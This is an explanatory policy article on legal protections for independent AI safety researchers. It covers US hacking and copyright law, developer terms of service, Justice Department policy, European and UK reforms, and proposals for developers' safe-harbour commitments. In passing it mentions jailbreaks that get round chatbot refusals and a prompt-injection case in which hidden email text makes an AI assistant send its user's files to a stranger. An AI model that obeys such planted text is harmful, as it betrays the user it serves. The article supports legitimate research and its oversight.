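# Legal safe harbours for independent AI safety research: who and what they should protect

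## What independent AI testers do and what the law can hold against them

A legal safe harbour is a rule or binding promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Computer security researchers have long relied on such arrangements, and independent AI testers now want them too. These testers are academics, journalists and hobbyists who look for dangerous, biased or insecure behaviour in products they did not build. Much of their work is evaluation, which means systematically testing what a system can do or tends to do. Some of it is red-teaming, in which the tester imitates an adversary to find flaws.

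Few people object to outside testing in principle. In July 2023 many prominent AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes that pledge as unevenly kept. The main disagreement is about whom to protect. Some proposals cover anyone who follows published rules, while others leave permission to the developer, the company that builds or provides the system. A third group would protect only researchers whom some body has vetted in advance. One can also argue for exempting nobody and instead narrowing the laws that testers break.

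### One project, step by step

Suppose four people in a US university lab want to test whether OpenAI's ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers in distress. They plan to pose as users of different ages, ask several thousand questions about self-harm and overdoses, score the answers and publish the results. This example uses ChatGPT because its rules are public and detailed, and the United States because its law governs many of the leading developers.

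Independent testers begin by opening accounts. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, a user must register with accurate information and may not share login details. A tester who registers as an invented fifteen-year-old breaks the first rule, and one who shares a password with colleagues breaks the second. The usual penalty is suspension. OpenAI could also claim for breach of contract, mostly in private arbitration, though it may go to court for an order to stop unauthorised use. The liability terms favour OpenAI. An organisation that uses the service, such as a university, agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if its use leads an outsider to bring a claim, while OpenAI caps its own liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is more.

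The team then sends its prompts to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". On a plain reading, the team breaches the contract with its first test question. It does so again if the chatbot refuses to answer and the team tries a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round the refusal.

Testers who jailbreak a model could also be accused of breaching section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A breach can lead to a civil suit, and it is a crime if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain, which would rarely describe a university team. It is doubtful that section 1201 covers jailbreaks, because a refusal mostly stops a model from writing new text, while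 the section concerns access to existing works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research. Some prompts also carry a legal risk that no developer can waive, because knowingly generating certain kinds of content, especially images, is a crime in some places.

A team that needs to put several thousand questions to a chatbot writes a script to send them. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bars bots from its consumer service unless they use its application programming interface (API), the channel that developers provide for other people's software. Moving to the API avoids that problem, but OpenAI also forbids its business and API customers to get round rate limits or safety measures. The move changes the experiment too, because a team cannot learn from the API alone what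 a teenager sees in the app. When a chatbot refuses a question, the cause may be a filter on the question, the model itself or the interface that shows the reply, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders have trouble telling which.

Storing the answers is the safest step, because OpenAI assigns ownership of output to the user. Sharing the transcripts is riskier. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train substitutes for those models, and since November 2026 it has said explicitly that the ban covers output from evaluations that somebody later uses or supplies for such training. A lab that publishes all its questions, answers and scores so that others can check the work therefore has some reason to check whether the ban applies to it.

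Last, the team publishes its findings. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on safety and bias problems in its models, asks researchers to report safety issues immediately, and reserves the right to take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited conduct that Anthropic reasonably believed exposed it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". An accurate paper about a dangerous chatbot could cause such harms.

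### What counts as access "without authorization"

The heaviest penalties on the list come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking. Under the Act, it is a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The statute covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and anyone who suffers damage or loss can sue. Liability therefore depends on who decides what is authorised. If a website's owner can withdraw authorisation through the terms of service, any breach of those terms could be a federal crime.

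Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, took that question to court without waiting to be prosecuted. To find out whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender, they planned to create fictitious job-seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They would label these as fake, but the sites' terms still prohibited false information.

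The case ended in March 2020, when Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA. Bates reasoned that such terms are long, changeable and seldom read, and that enforcing them through criminal law would risk turning each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". On this reading, a person lacks authorisation only after getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password check meant to admit somebody else, and logging in with an account one has created does not count.

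In *Van Buren v. United States* (June 2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded authorised access when he used his valid login for a plainly improper purpose. The case did not involve researchers; Nathan Van Buren had searched a licence-plate database for an acquaintance who offered him about $5,000. The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system, and a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorised. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, added that the government's broader reading would criminalise using a pseudonym on Facebook.

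Neither decision settles the question. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to say whether only technology can restrict access to a computer or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a legal briefing for Congress, lists several ways to read that footnote. A written rule might count if it bars access to a whole area, such as an employer's rule against opening the games folder. A letter telling a particular user to stop might also revoke that user's permission. In *Sandvig*, Bates expressly left undecided the effect of such letters and the researchers' free-speech claim, and noted that breaking terms of service may still bring civil liability under other laws. *Sandvig* also does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) observed.

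The lab testing the chatbot is allowed access as long as its accounts work, because it is typing text into a service open to any registered user and reading the replies. A developer would also struggle to sue, because the CFAA defines damage and loss in terms of technical harm, such as corrupted files, and an embarrassing transcript is not technical harm. The team's legal position worsens if OpenAI suspends its accounts and tells it in writing to stop. If a student then registers again with a new email address, that looks much more like bypassing an access barrier. A prompt that extracts another customer's data would be legally dangerous even before any suspension.

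In the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a scholar who uses and teaches such methods understands why colleagues still worry but finds "less to worry about" since the decision. That seems right for ordinary prompting. The most likely penalty is losing an account, and the next most likely is a contract claim. Prosecution is a remote risk until someone has told the tester individually to keep out.

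### Three kinds of tester and four kinds of protection

Almost none of this applies to OpenAI's own staff when they send the same prompts, because their employer has told them to. Contractors and invited experts also have permission, within limits the developer sets. Independent researchers, whom the developer does not employ, pay or direct, can rely only on the terms that every customer gets.

Testing that a company runs or authorises is less credible. Longpre and colleagues argue that outsiders can rarely reproduce a company's reports on its internal red-teaming, and that a developer that picks its own outside testers creates a familiar conflict of interest. The line between authorised and independent testing is not always clear. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises work that the company does not direct, but OpenAI chooses whom to subsidise and replies only to the applicants it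 selects.

What an independent tester would gain from a "safe harbour" depends on who grants it and in what form.

| Protection | Who grants it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory immunity | Legislature | The claim or charge itself | Claims that the statute does not list |
| Defence at trial | Legislature or courts | A judgment or conviction, if the facts fit the conditions | The cost and strain of the case |
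| Prosecutors' policy | Prosecuting authority | Most charges by that authority, while the policy lasts | Civil suits, other prosecutors, a change of policy |
| Company's promise | Developer | The developer's own claims | Prosecution, and suits by outsiders |

The last two are the easiest to obtain but also the easiest to lose. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but courts have given little weight to charging policies as protection against prosecution. The US Supreme Court noted that an earlier policy described prosecution over terms of service as possibly unwarranted but did not rule it out. In *Sandvig*, the head of the department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution over nearly harmless conduct was not "impossible", and Judge Bates found the threat credible enough to let the case proceed.

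The protection a company's promise gives depends on its wording. Longpre and colleagues propose a promise in which the developer gives up claims under the DMCA, waives the terms that forbid the research, and declares the work "authorized" under the CFAA. That declaration should also help a defendant in a criminal case, since the charge depends on a lack of authorisation, but the prosecutor is not a party to the promise. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), proposed a standard promise for AI research in 2026. Developers can choose whether to adopt it.

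Protection from liability does not guarantee access. Even if a statute barred every lawsuit against a testing lab, OpenAI could still close the lab's accounts. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask for a separate technical safe harbour, in which developers commit not to suspend or throttle good-faith researchers and to reinstate any they penalise by mistake. This matters more for chatbots than it did for search engines or social media, because a tester needs an account to use most of the leading models and cannot see the answers other people get. Even a secure account may not be enough, because rigorous work often requires things that legal immunity does not provide, such as a version of the model that does not change during the study or the probabilities behind its answers. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, attracted so much early research partly because a team could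 run them on its own machines, where nobody could suspend its access.

### How far the risk deters research

The fullest evidence of deterrence comes from a March 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection. The legal safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as account break-ins, and left out jailbreaks, hate speech and the other problems safety researchers study. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith. The researchers found an appeals process for suspended users at only three companies. Cohere did better than most because it allowed adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed the flaws properly, though, as the researchers noted in a summary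 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, it made no explicit legal promise.

The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts used for public-interest research, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. It withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but it does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors. Southen and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. In its terms at the time, Midjourney promised to "come find You and collect that money" if a user knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company anything.

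Longpre and colleagues also cite the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. When it asked the court to dismiss the case, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. The Times was collecting evidence for its lawsuit, so the episode is a poor guide to how a developer would treat a university. But it shows that a leading developer was willing to call adversarial prompting hacking in a court filing.

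It is harder to say how much research all this prevents. The paper's account of researchers choosing tamer topics, delaying disclosure or sharing results only with friends comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not a survey. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up or never began, which would hide some of the deterrence. But they were also campaigning for a remedy, which may have led them to overstate it. They describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and list dozens of published attacks on commercial models, so plenty of people went ahead. Mislove, a professor, testified under oath in *Sandvig* to having done such research before and meaning to do more, but said that exposing students to possible prosecution "really weigh[s] heavily on my mind". The February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI again found no major developer with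 comprehensive protections, but it relies on the same seven-company review and adds no new cases.

The companies' own rules have changed since then, and OpenAI's have become more protective of research in some ways and less in others. In 2024 its usage policy still let users circumvent safeguards for research that followed its publication policy, according to a copy of the wording kept by the website WiredWhite. OpenAI also extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the Longpre paper. The list of prohibited uses in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, no longer has the exception for research and includes the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

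Meanwhile, the channels for reporting flaws grew. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for findings such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy for cataloguing security vulnerabilities and directs people who report them to other channels.

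The November 2026 policy keeps both bans. A passage about training rival models also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but the policy does not distinguish an unrequested safety evaluation from unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. If a lab asked for an exception and got no reply, its testing would still be unsolicited.

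## How security law defines good-faith research

Proposals to protect AI testers mostly take their idea of good faith from computer security. Many copy wording that came from US copyright law and that the Justice Department adopted in 2022 for deciding whom to charge with hacking. Belgium and Portugal have gone further by changing their criminal law, but with stricter conditions. All these rules suit someone who finds a security flaw in a computer system much better than someone who catches a chatbot giving bad advice.

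### The permanent copyright exceptions

Copyright law affects security researchers because software is copyrighted. Someone who breaks a digital lock on a car's software to look for flaws in the brakes can violate section 1201 of the DMCA without pirating anything. Congress foresaw part of this problem when it passed the Act in 1998 and included two permanent exceptions for researchers (*Title 17—Copyrights § 1201*).

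Subsection (g) covers research into flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works. A researcher may break the encryption on a lawfully obtained copy of a published work if the research requires it. They must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, though they need not succeed. A court deciding who qualifies must consider whether the person spread their findings in a way likely to advance knowledge or in a way that helps infringers and intruders. It must also consider whether they study, work or have suitable training in the field, and whether and when they told the copyright owner what they had found.

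Subsection (j) covers security testing, which it defines as requiring "the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer. Courts then consider whether the tester used the findings solely to make that owner's system more secure or shared them directly with its developer, and whether the tester handled them in a way that does not help anyone infringe copyright or break in.

Neither exception helps the university lab that wants to test ChatGPT. A chatbot's refusal is not encryption, so subsection (g) does not apply. Subsection (j) would require OpenAI's authorisation, and OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who breaks another law, including the CFAA, also loses the copyright protection that both exceptions provide.

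### The temporary exemption and what researchers got changed

Congress also set up a way to add exemptions later. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, decides whether the ban on circumvention hinders lawful uses of particular kinds of work. If so, the Librarian lifts the ban for the affected users for the next three years.

In 2015 the Librarian used this power to adopt a general exemption for security research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and certain medical devices. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, test it in a "controlled environment" and break no other law. The digital-rights group CDT (2016) thanked the Copyright Office but called the exemption a "temporary fix".

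In the next round, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the office to remove the condition about other laws, both uses of the word "solely", and the rule that researchers must use their findings "primarily" to promote security or safety.

They got some of the changes they wanted. In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of device types, which had left out much industrial and commercial equipment. The Librarian also removed the word "controlled", which had made researchers unsure whether they could test a system in realistic conditions. In 2021 the Librarian replaced the condition about other laws, under which any unrelated offence also became a copyright violation, with a warning that the exemption is no defence to claims under those laws. "Solely" and "primarily" have survived every round, probably because they are the main words that distinguish a researcher from an attacker.

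The exemption covers only work on a lawfully acquired device, or on someone else's computer with the owner's authorisation. A lab that downloads a model and runs it on its own machine could meet that condition, but a lab testing ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers would need OpenAI's agreement. Temporary exemptions also lift only the ban on circumvention itself, not Section 1201's separate ban on distributing tools made for circumvention, so a researcher who publishes working code needs some other protection.

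The present exemption runs until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for renewal requests. Specter's (2026) *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, which covers the security-research exemption, is dated the same day. It needed only a short explanation and a sworn statement that nothing material had changed. Anyone who wants different wording has to file a separate petition. Renewal is therefore easy, but each renewal keeps the 2015 wording for another three years.

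### The Justice Department's definition, clause by clause

The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors has included a version of this definition since May 2022. A prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and meant to carry out, good-faith security research. The department said in its press release that this was the first time its policy had directed that such research should not be charged.

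The definition has three conditions. The person must access a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". And the person must use what they learn primarily to improve security or safety, either for that whole class of device, machine or online service or for its users. The policy's only example of bad faith is looking for security holes to extort the owner. The cases below apply the definition to an imaginary hospital website where patients read their records.

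To meet the "solely for testing" condition, a researcher must have no other purpose. Suppose she notices that each patient's page has a number in its web address. If she changes the number to test whether a stranger's record opens, then closes the record and reports the flaw, she meets the condition. She doesn't meet it if she changes the number because she wants to read her neighbour's record, even if she also reports the flaw. An extortionist fails too, because extortion is another purpose.

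The meaning of "solely" is less clear for someone who hopes for a bug bounty, a publication or a job. A very strict reading would exclude nearly every professional. The more sensible reading is that the word limits what the person does inside the computer, whatever they hope to gain from the work. But the policy does not say this explicitly, so it is understandable that Felten and Halderman wanted the word removed.

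The research must be *designed to avoid harm*. The researcher meets this condition if she creates two dummy patients and checks whether one can read the other's record. She should still meet it if an unforeseen fault then crashes the site, since the condition concerns how she designed the work. However sincere she is, she fails it if she floods the live site with traffic while doctors are relying on it, to see whether it crashes.

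The information from the research must be used primarily for security or safety. The researcher passes if she tells the hospital and the software's maker about the flaw, waits for a fix and then publishes a paper that helps her get promoted, because "primarily" allows side benefits. She fails if she sells the flaw to a broker who supplies burglars, or if she starts out honestly but then refuses to give the hospital the details until it pays her. An investor who bets against the software company's shares and then publishes the flaw is a hard case, because patients end up safer but the investor used the information mainly to make money.

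The last condition differs greatly from subsection (j) of the copyright law, where a court considers whether the findings served the owner or went to the developer. Under the Justice Department's policy, benefits to patients at other hospitals count too, and research can be in good faith even if it embarrasses the company. A rival company could arguably qualify as well if it probes the hospital's website to fix the same flaw in its own product, because that improves the security of the same class of services.

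The department's version also covers online services, while the copyright exemption refers only to devices and machines. Without that addition, the definition would be hard to apply to online chatbots.

### Other limits on federal charges

For the lab testing ChatGPT, the policy's treatment of terms-of-service violations matters more than its definition of good faith. The department will not charge people with exceeding authorised access merely because they broke the terms of a web service open to the public. Its examples include using a pseudonym on a social network and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* planned to do. On this basis, the lab looks safe from federal prosecution for posing as a fifteen-year-old, whatever the purpose of the study.

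That changes once the testers receive and understand an unambiguous written demand from the company to stop. The department will treat them as unauthorised from then on. They could still point to the good-faith definition, because a prosecutor has to weigh it in every case under the Act. But the department's commitment here is weaker, because a prosecutor "should" decline to charge good-faith research, whereas the department "will not" bring cases based on terms of service alone.

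The policy requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If they plan to go against certain written recommendations from that section, they must first inform the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official.

The policy does not bind anyone outside the department. It ends with a statement that it is only guidance for government attorneys and creates no right that a party can enforce in court. A company that sues under the CFAA does so in its own right, and the department cannot drop the company's case. State prosecutors enforce their own states' computer crime laws and do not answer to the department. One of the listed considerations for federal prosecutors deciding whether to bring a case is whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if the department declined. A researcher could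 therefore avoid federal charges and still face charges in a state court.

### Where the wording stops fitting AI

The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" makes the definition hard to apply to AI. Some AI failures fit it easily, such as when hidden text in an email makes an AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger.

A chatbot can give worse advice about renting a flat to people with certain surnames without anyone having broken in or improperly read or altered data. The Justice Department says its hacking policy aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored information, and the biased advice threatens none of these. Neither does a chatbot's bad response to a suicidal teenager.

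Jailbreaks partly resemble security research because the tester defeats a safeguard. But that safeguard protects the public from what the model might write, and the tester may never reach anyone else's information. A prosecutor could choose whether to call a jailbreak a vulnerability.

The word "safety" appears in the definition only in the condition on how researchers use their findings. A study of self-harm advice would meet that condition but could still fail the first one, because its purpose was not to find a security flaw.

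Ordinary prompting is probably not unauthorised access, so in criminal cases this gap matters mainly when a tester crosses a barrier. Suppose OpenAI suspends two researchers and orders them in writing to stay away, and both register again to finish their work. The one studying data leaks can ask a prosecutor to decline the case on the ground that the work was good-faith security research. The one studying racial bias did the same thing but has a much weaker argument.

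The wording also matters because others copy it. If a developer uses the definition in its own promise to researchers, that promise excludes research on bias and harmful advice, even if the developer never states the exclusion.

The Justice Department seemed ready to deal with some of this in 2024. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the department was revising its 2017 vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red-teaming for both security and safety research. The framework advises organisations that want to invite outsiders to report flaws. A better version could help a willing developer write clearer permission, but it would not change whom prosecutors charge.

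HackerOne pressed the department to explain how its good-faith policy applies to AI, but little seems to have come of it. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company went ahead with its own voluntary scheme in January 2026 without that guidance. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the department's language had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has an interest in the matter because it sells services to companies that want outside testing, but the policy's text supports Cohen's point. The chapter in the prosecutors' manual is still dated May 2022 and does not mention AI.

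### Belgium and Portugal put protection into criminal law

Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission. The protection covers anyone, with or without qualifications, who reports what they find to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. A law of April 2024 replaced the original rules and set fixed deadlines for reporting.

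Portugal followed with Decree-Law 125/2025, which the government published on 4 December 2025, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal* reports that it took effect on 3 April 2026. The decree-law adds Article 8.º-A to the country's cybercrime law, under a heading that ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) translates as "Acts Not Considered Offenses Due to Public Interest in Cybersecurity". The article can excuse unauthorised access and data interception.

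| | US charging policy | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Federal prosecutors should decline the case | The conduct is not an offence | The conduct is not an offence |
| Purpose | Solely good-faith work on a security flaw | No intent to defraud or do harm | Solely to find flaws the tester did not create, and so improve security |
| Reporting | No deadline | Brief notice within 24 hours of discovery, full report within 72 hours | Immediately, to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
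| Payment | No extortion | No separate rule, but a threat to publish unless paid would show fraudulent intent | Nothing beyond ordinary professional pay |
| Methods | Designed to avoid harm | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report the flaw | Only what is necessary, with no phishing, malware or attacks that overload a system |
| Data | No specific rule | No more than the proportionality rule allows | Kept confidential, and deleted within ten days of the flaw being fixed |

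Under these laws, a defendant who meets the conditions has a legal defence, whereas the American policy leaves researchers dependent on a prosecutor's goodwill. In return, both countries regulate what researchers do after discovering a flaw in far more detail than the American policy does. Belgium also forbids researchers to publish a flaw without the national centre's agreement, which gives a government body control over when it is published.

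The deadlines are demanding but workable for ordinary security flaws, because a researcher knows when a stranger's medical record appears on the screen. An AI evaluation rarely has such a clear moment of discovery. A lab may need several thousand answers and a week of statistical analysis before it can tell that a chatbot treats two groups differently, so it is unclear when the 24 hours would begin.

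Portugal's requirement to delete data once a flaw is fixed raises a similar problem. It is clearly right for a stranger's medical record exposed by a hospital's website, but an AI lab needs to keep its transcripts so that others can check its scoring, and a developer may reduce a bad behaviour without ever fixing it completely. The limit on payment could also be a problem because it is unclear whether a bug bounty counts as ordinary professional pay.

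Both laws concern vulnerabilities in computer systems, so research on the biased chatbot is no better protected in Portugal or Belgium than in the United States. One idea in their conditions, proportionality, is useful for AI. A rule that testers may do only what they need to establish the problem can apply to bias or dangerous advice as easily as to a broken login page. It would let a lab ask a question a thousand times if it needed that many answers to measure a failure rate, but it would not justify collecting other users' conversations.

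### The United Kingdom is still promising reform

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. Several members of the House of Lords have proposed amendments to add one. In early 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected two of them because they might create a loophole for criminals, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*.

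The government then changed its position. In December 2025, according to Computer Weekly, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was considering a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, "as long as they meet certain safeguards". In February 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that the only question left was how to reform the Act. An MP withdrew a proposed clause after this assurance, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The government included reform in its legislative programme in May 2026.

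The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on people briefed on the proposals, describes severe safeguards. The defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to do the testing personally and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not confirm that it was real or find out how serious it was. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people have, roughly 0.4% of the workforce.

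Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The criticism is fair, because training was only one of several factors for American courts judging encryption research, whereas the British plan would require accreditation. Many people who report flaws are students, hobbyists and academics with no reason to seek chartered status. The government reasonably worries about giving criminals a defence, but restricting the defence by conduct would address that worry more directly than restricting it by nationality.

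As described, the plan would be almost useless for testing AI, because an evaluation measures how often a model fails, and a tester who must stop at the first failure cannot measure that. The proposals also do not address AI agents, which security companies increasingly use to search for flaws. If an accredited researcher leaves an agent testing overnight, it is unclear whether the researcher carried out the test personally.

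These terms may still change. The Home Office told The Record that it was refining the proposal. When the government announced the reform in May, The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the legislation was expected to reach Parliament before the end of 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, by late November the government was expected to introduce it in 2027, so the 1990 Act still applies to British researchers for now.

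### How well the rules have worked

Evidence about the effects of these rules is limited. The Justice Department's policy does not require it to publish how many cases it declines because the suspect was a good-faith researcher, and Portugal's law has been in force for only eight months.

Some evidence suggests that the American exemption has not ended legal threats. In his petition, Specter cites a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas of researchers' experiences of legal risk, and reports that many still receive threats over their work and that the DMCA remains a concern. Specter was asking for the exemption to continue, so he had reason to stress the danger. But the same evidence could also cast doubt on how well the exemption works, because if threats continue after a decade of protection, either it is too narrow or companies send them regardless. Even a weak claim can frighten a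 researcher, because defending against it costs money.

The main evidence on whether protection shelters criminals comes from the British industry's campaign for reform. Its members told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have more permissive rules, and that none of them has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is mildly reassuring, but the campaigners want the law changed, and a lack of reported difficulty is weaker evidence than a study of failed prosecutions would be.

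The British experience also suggests why researchers want more than a prosecutor's goodwill. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups told The Record that a company cannot get professional insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance, and some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws.

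## Protecting anyone who follows published rules

The reported British plan would protect about 300 accredited people. The opposite approach is to judge testers only by what they do. Alex Abdo and four colleagues drafted such a rule for research on social media in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in January 2022. Longpre and colleagues drew on it two years later for their AI proposal.

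### A rule for social media research

One case behind the 2022 proposal was Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that two New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, used to study advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed it to record the adverts Facebook showed them. The researchers found substantial flaws in how Facebook enforced its policies on political adverts. In autumn 2020 Facebook told them to stop, because its terms forbid automated data collection without permission. When they refused, it suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's official data tools.

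The Institute's draft bill would protect "any person" from lawsuits and prosecution for collecting certain information from a platform, if the project met the bill's conditions. The person may collect public posts automatically, use data that volunteers donate, or set up research accounts. The project must aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the person may not use the information for anything else or pass it to a government body. They must take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading users with research accounts. They must also avoid materially burdening the platform's systems.

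The bill does not require a degree, an employer or a press card. The Knight Institute argues that people without formal credentials do much of the useful work, and that "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define. If platforms or the government decided who qualified, they could undermine the protection, and a narrow definition might violate the First Amendment. In one of the paper's examples, journalists at Gizmodo built a tool to study Facebook's friend suggestions and found that it was recommending sex workers to their own clients. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and a rule limited to academics would not have protected the journalists.

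In 2018 the Institute had asked Facebook to adopt a voluntary version by adding an exception for public-interest research to its terms. After several months Facebook declined, saying it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. The Institute replies that US law already makes this kind of distinction for medical research, which can use very sensitive health records under set conditions. The comparison is imperfect because medical researchers mostly need the patient's consent before they start, whereas this rule would let people start and justify themselves later.

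Three senators put the Institute's text almost word for word into a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. A version introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2022, S. 5339, had both this safe harbour and a separate immunity for "qualified researchers", so the two approaches can coexist in one bill. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended the next month. Its safe harbour covered only social media. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged Congress to extend the proposal to generative AI. More than 350 researchers and advocates had already signed an open letter asking for AI safe harbours, but several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

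### What each side promises

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two commitments to researchers who follow the developers' published rules. The table applies these commitments to the lab testing ChatGPT. The first five entries cover the legal safe harbour, and the rest cover the technical one.

| The developer promises to | Effect for the lab |
|---|---|
| Neither threaten nor bring legal action over good-faith research that follows the rules | No threatening letters, as well as no lawsuit |
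| Make no DMCA claim | A jailbreak cannot lead to a circumvention suit by OpenAI |
| Treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws | OpenAI cannot call the prompts hacking |
| Waive any terms that forbid the research, for that purpose only | The ban on unsolicited testing no longer applies to the study, but still applies to other uses of the accounts |
| Make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues | Public support, though no money for lawyers |
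| Make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts | Fewer suspensions, but no guarantee |
| Not limit research because it is against the company's interests | An embarrassing topic is no reason to refuse |
| Run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review | The lab can apply for access and expect an answer |
| Offer a transparent appeal against suspension | The lab can contest a mistake |
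| Reinstate accounts it penalised for good-faith research | The lab can finish the study |

In return, researchers may test only the systems the developer has listed as in scope. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They may not invade privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other people's use of the service. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

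The proposal sketches how a developer could tell researchers from other users and handle appeals. A team registers its members' names and affiliations, its API key, its timetable and the forbidden topics it plans to test. If the developer's systems flag an unregistered account, the developer can suspend it. If the account is registered, the developer checks whether the team belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden prompts match its plan and whether it has broken the disclosure rules. A suspended team can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

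This sketch of a technical safe harbour is less open than the legal promises. A hobbyist who follows the rules would be safe from a lawsuit, but without a recognised institution they could easily fail the developer's check and lose their account. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, might have had the same trouble. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and similar bodies approve researchers, which moves the technical safe harbour further from a rule based only on conduct.

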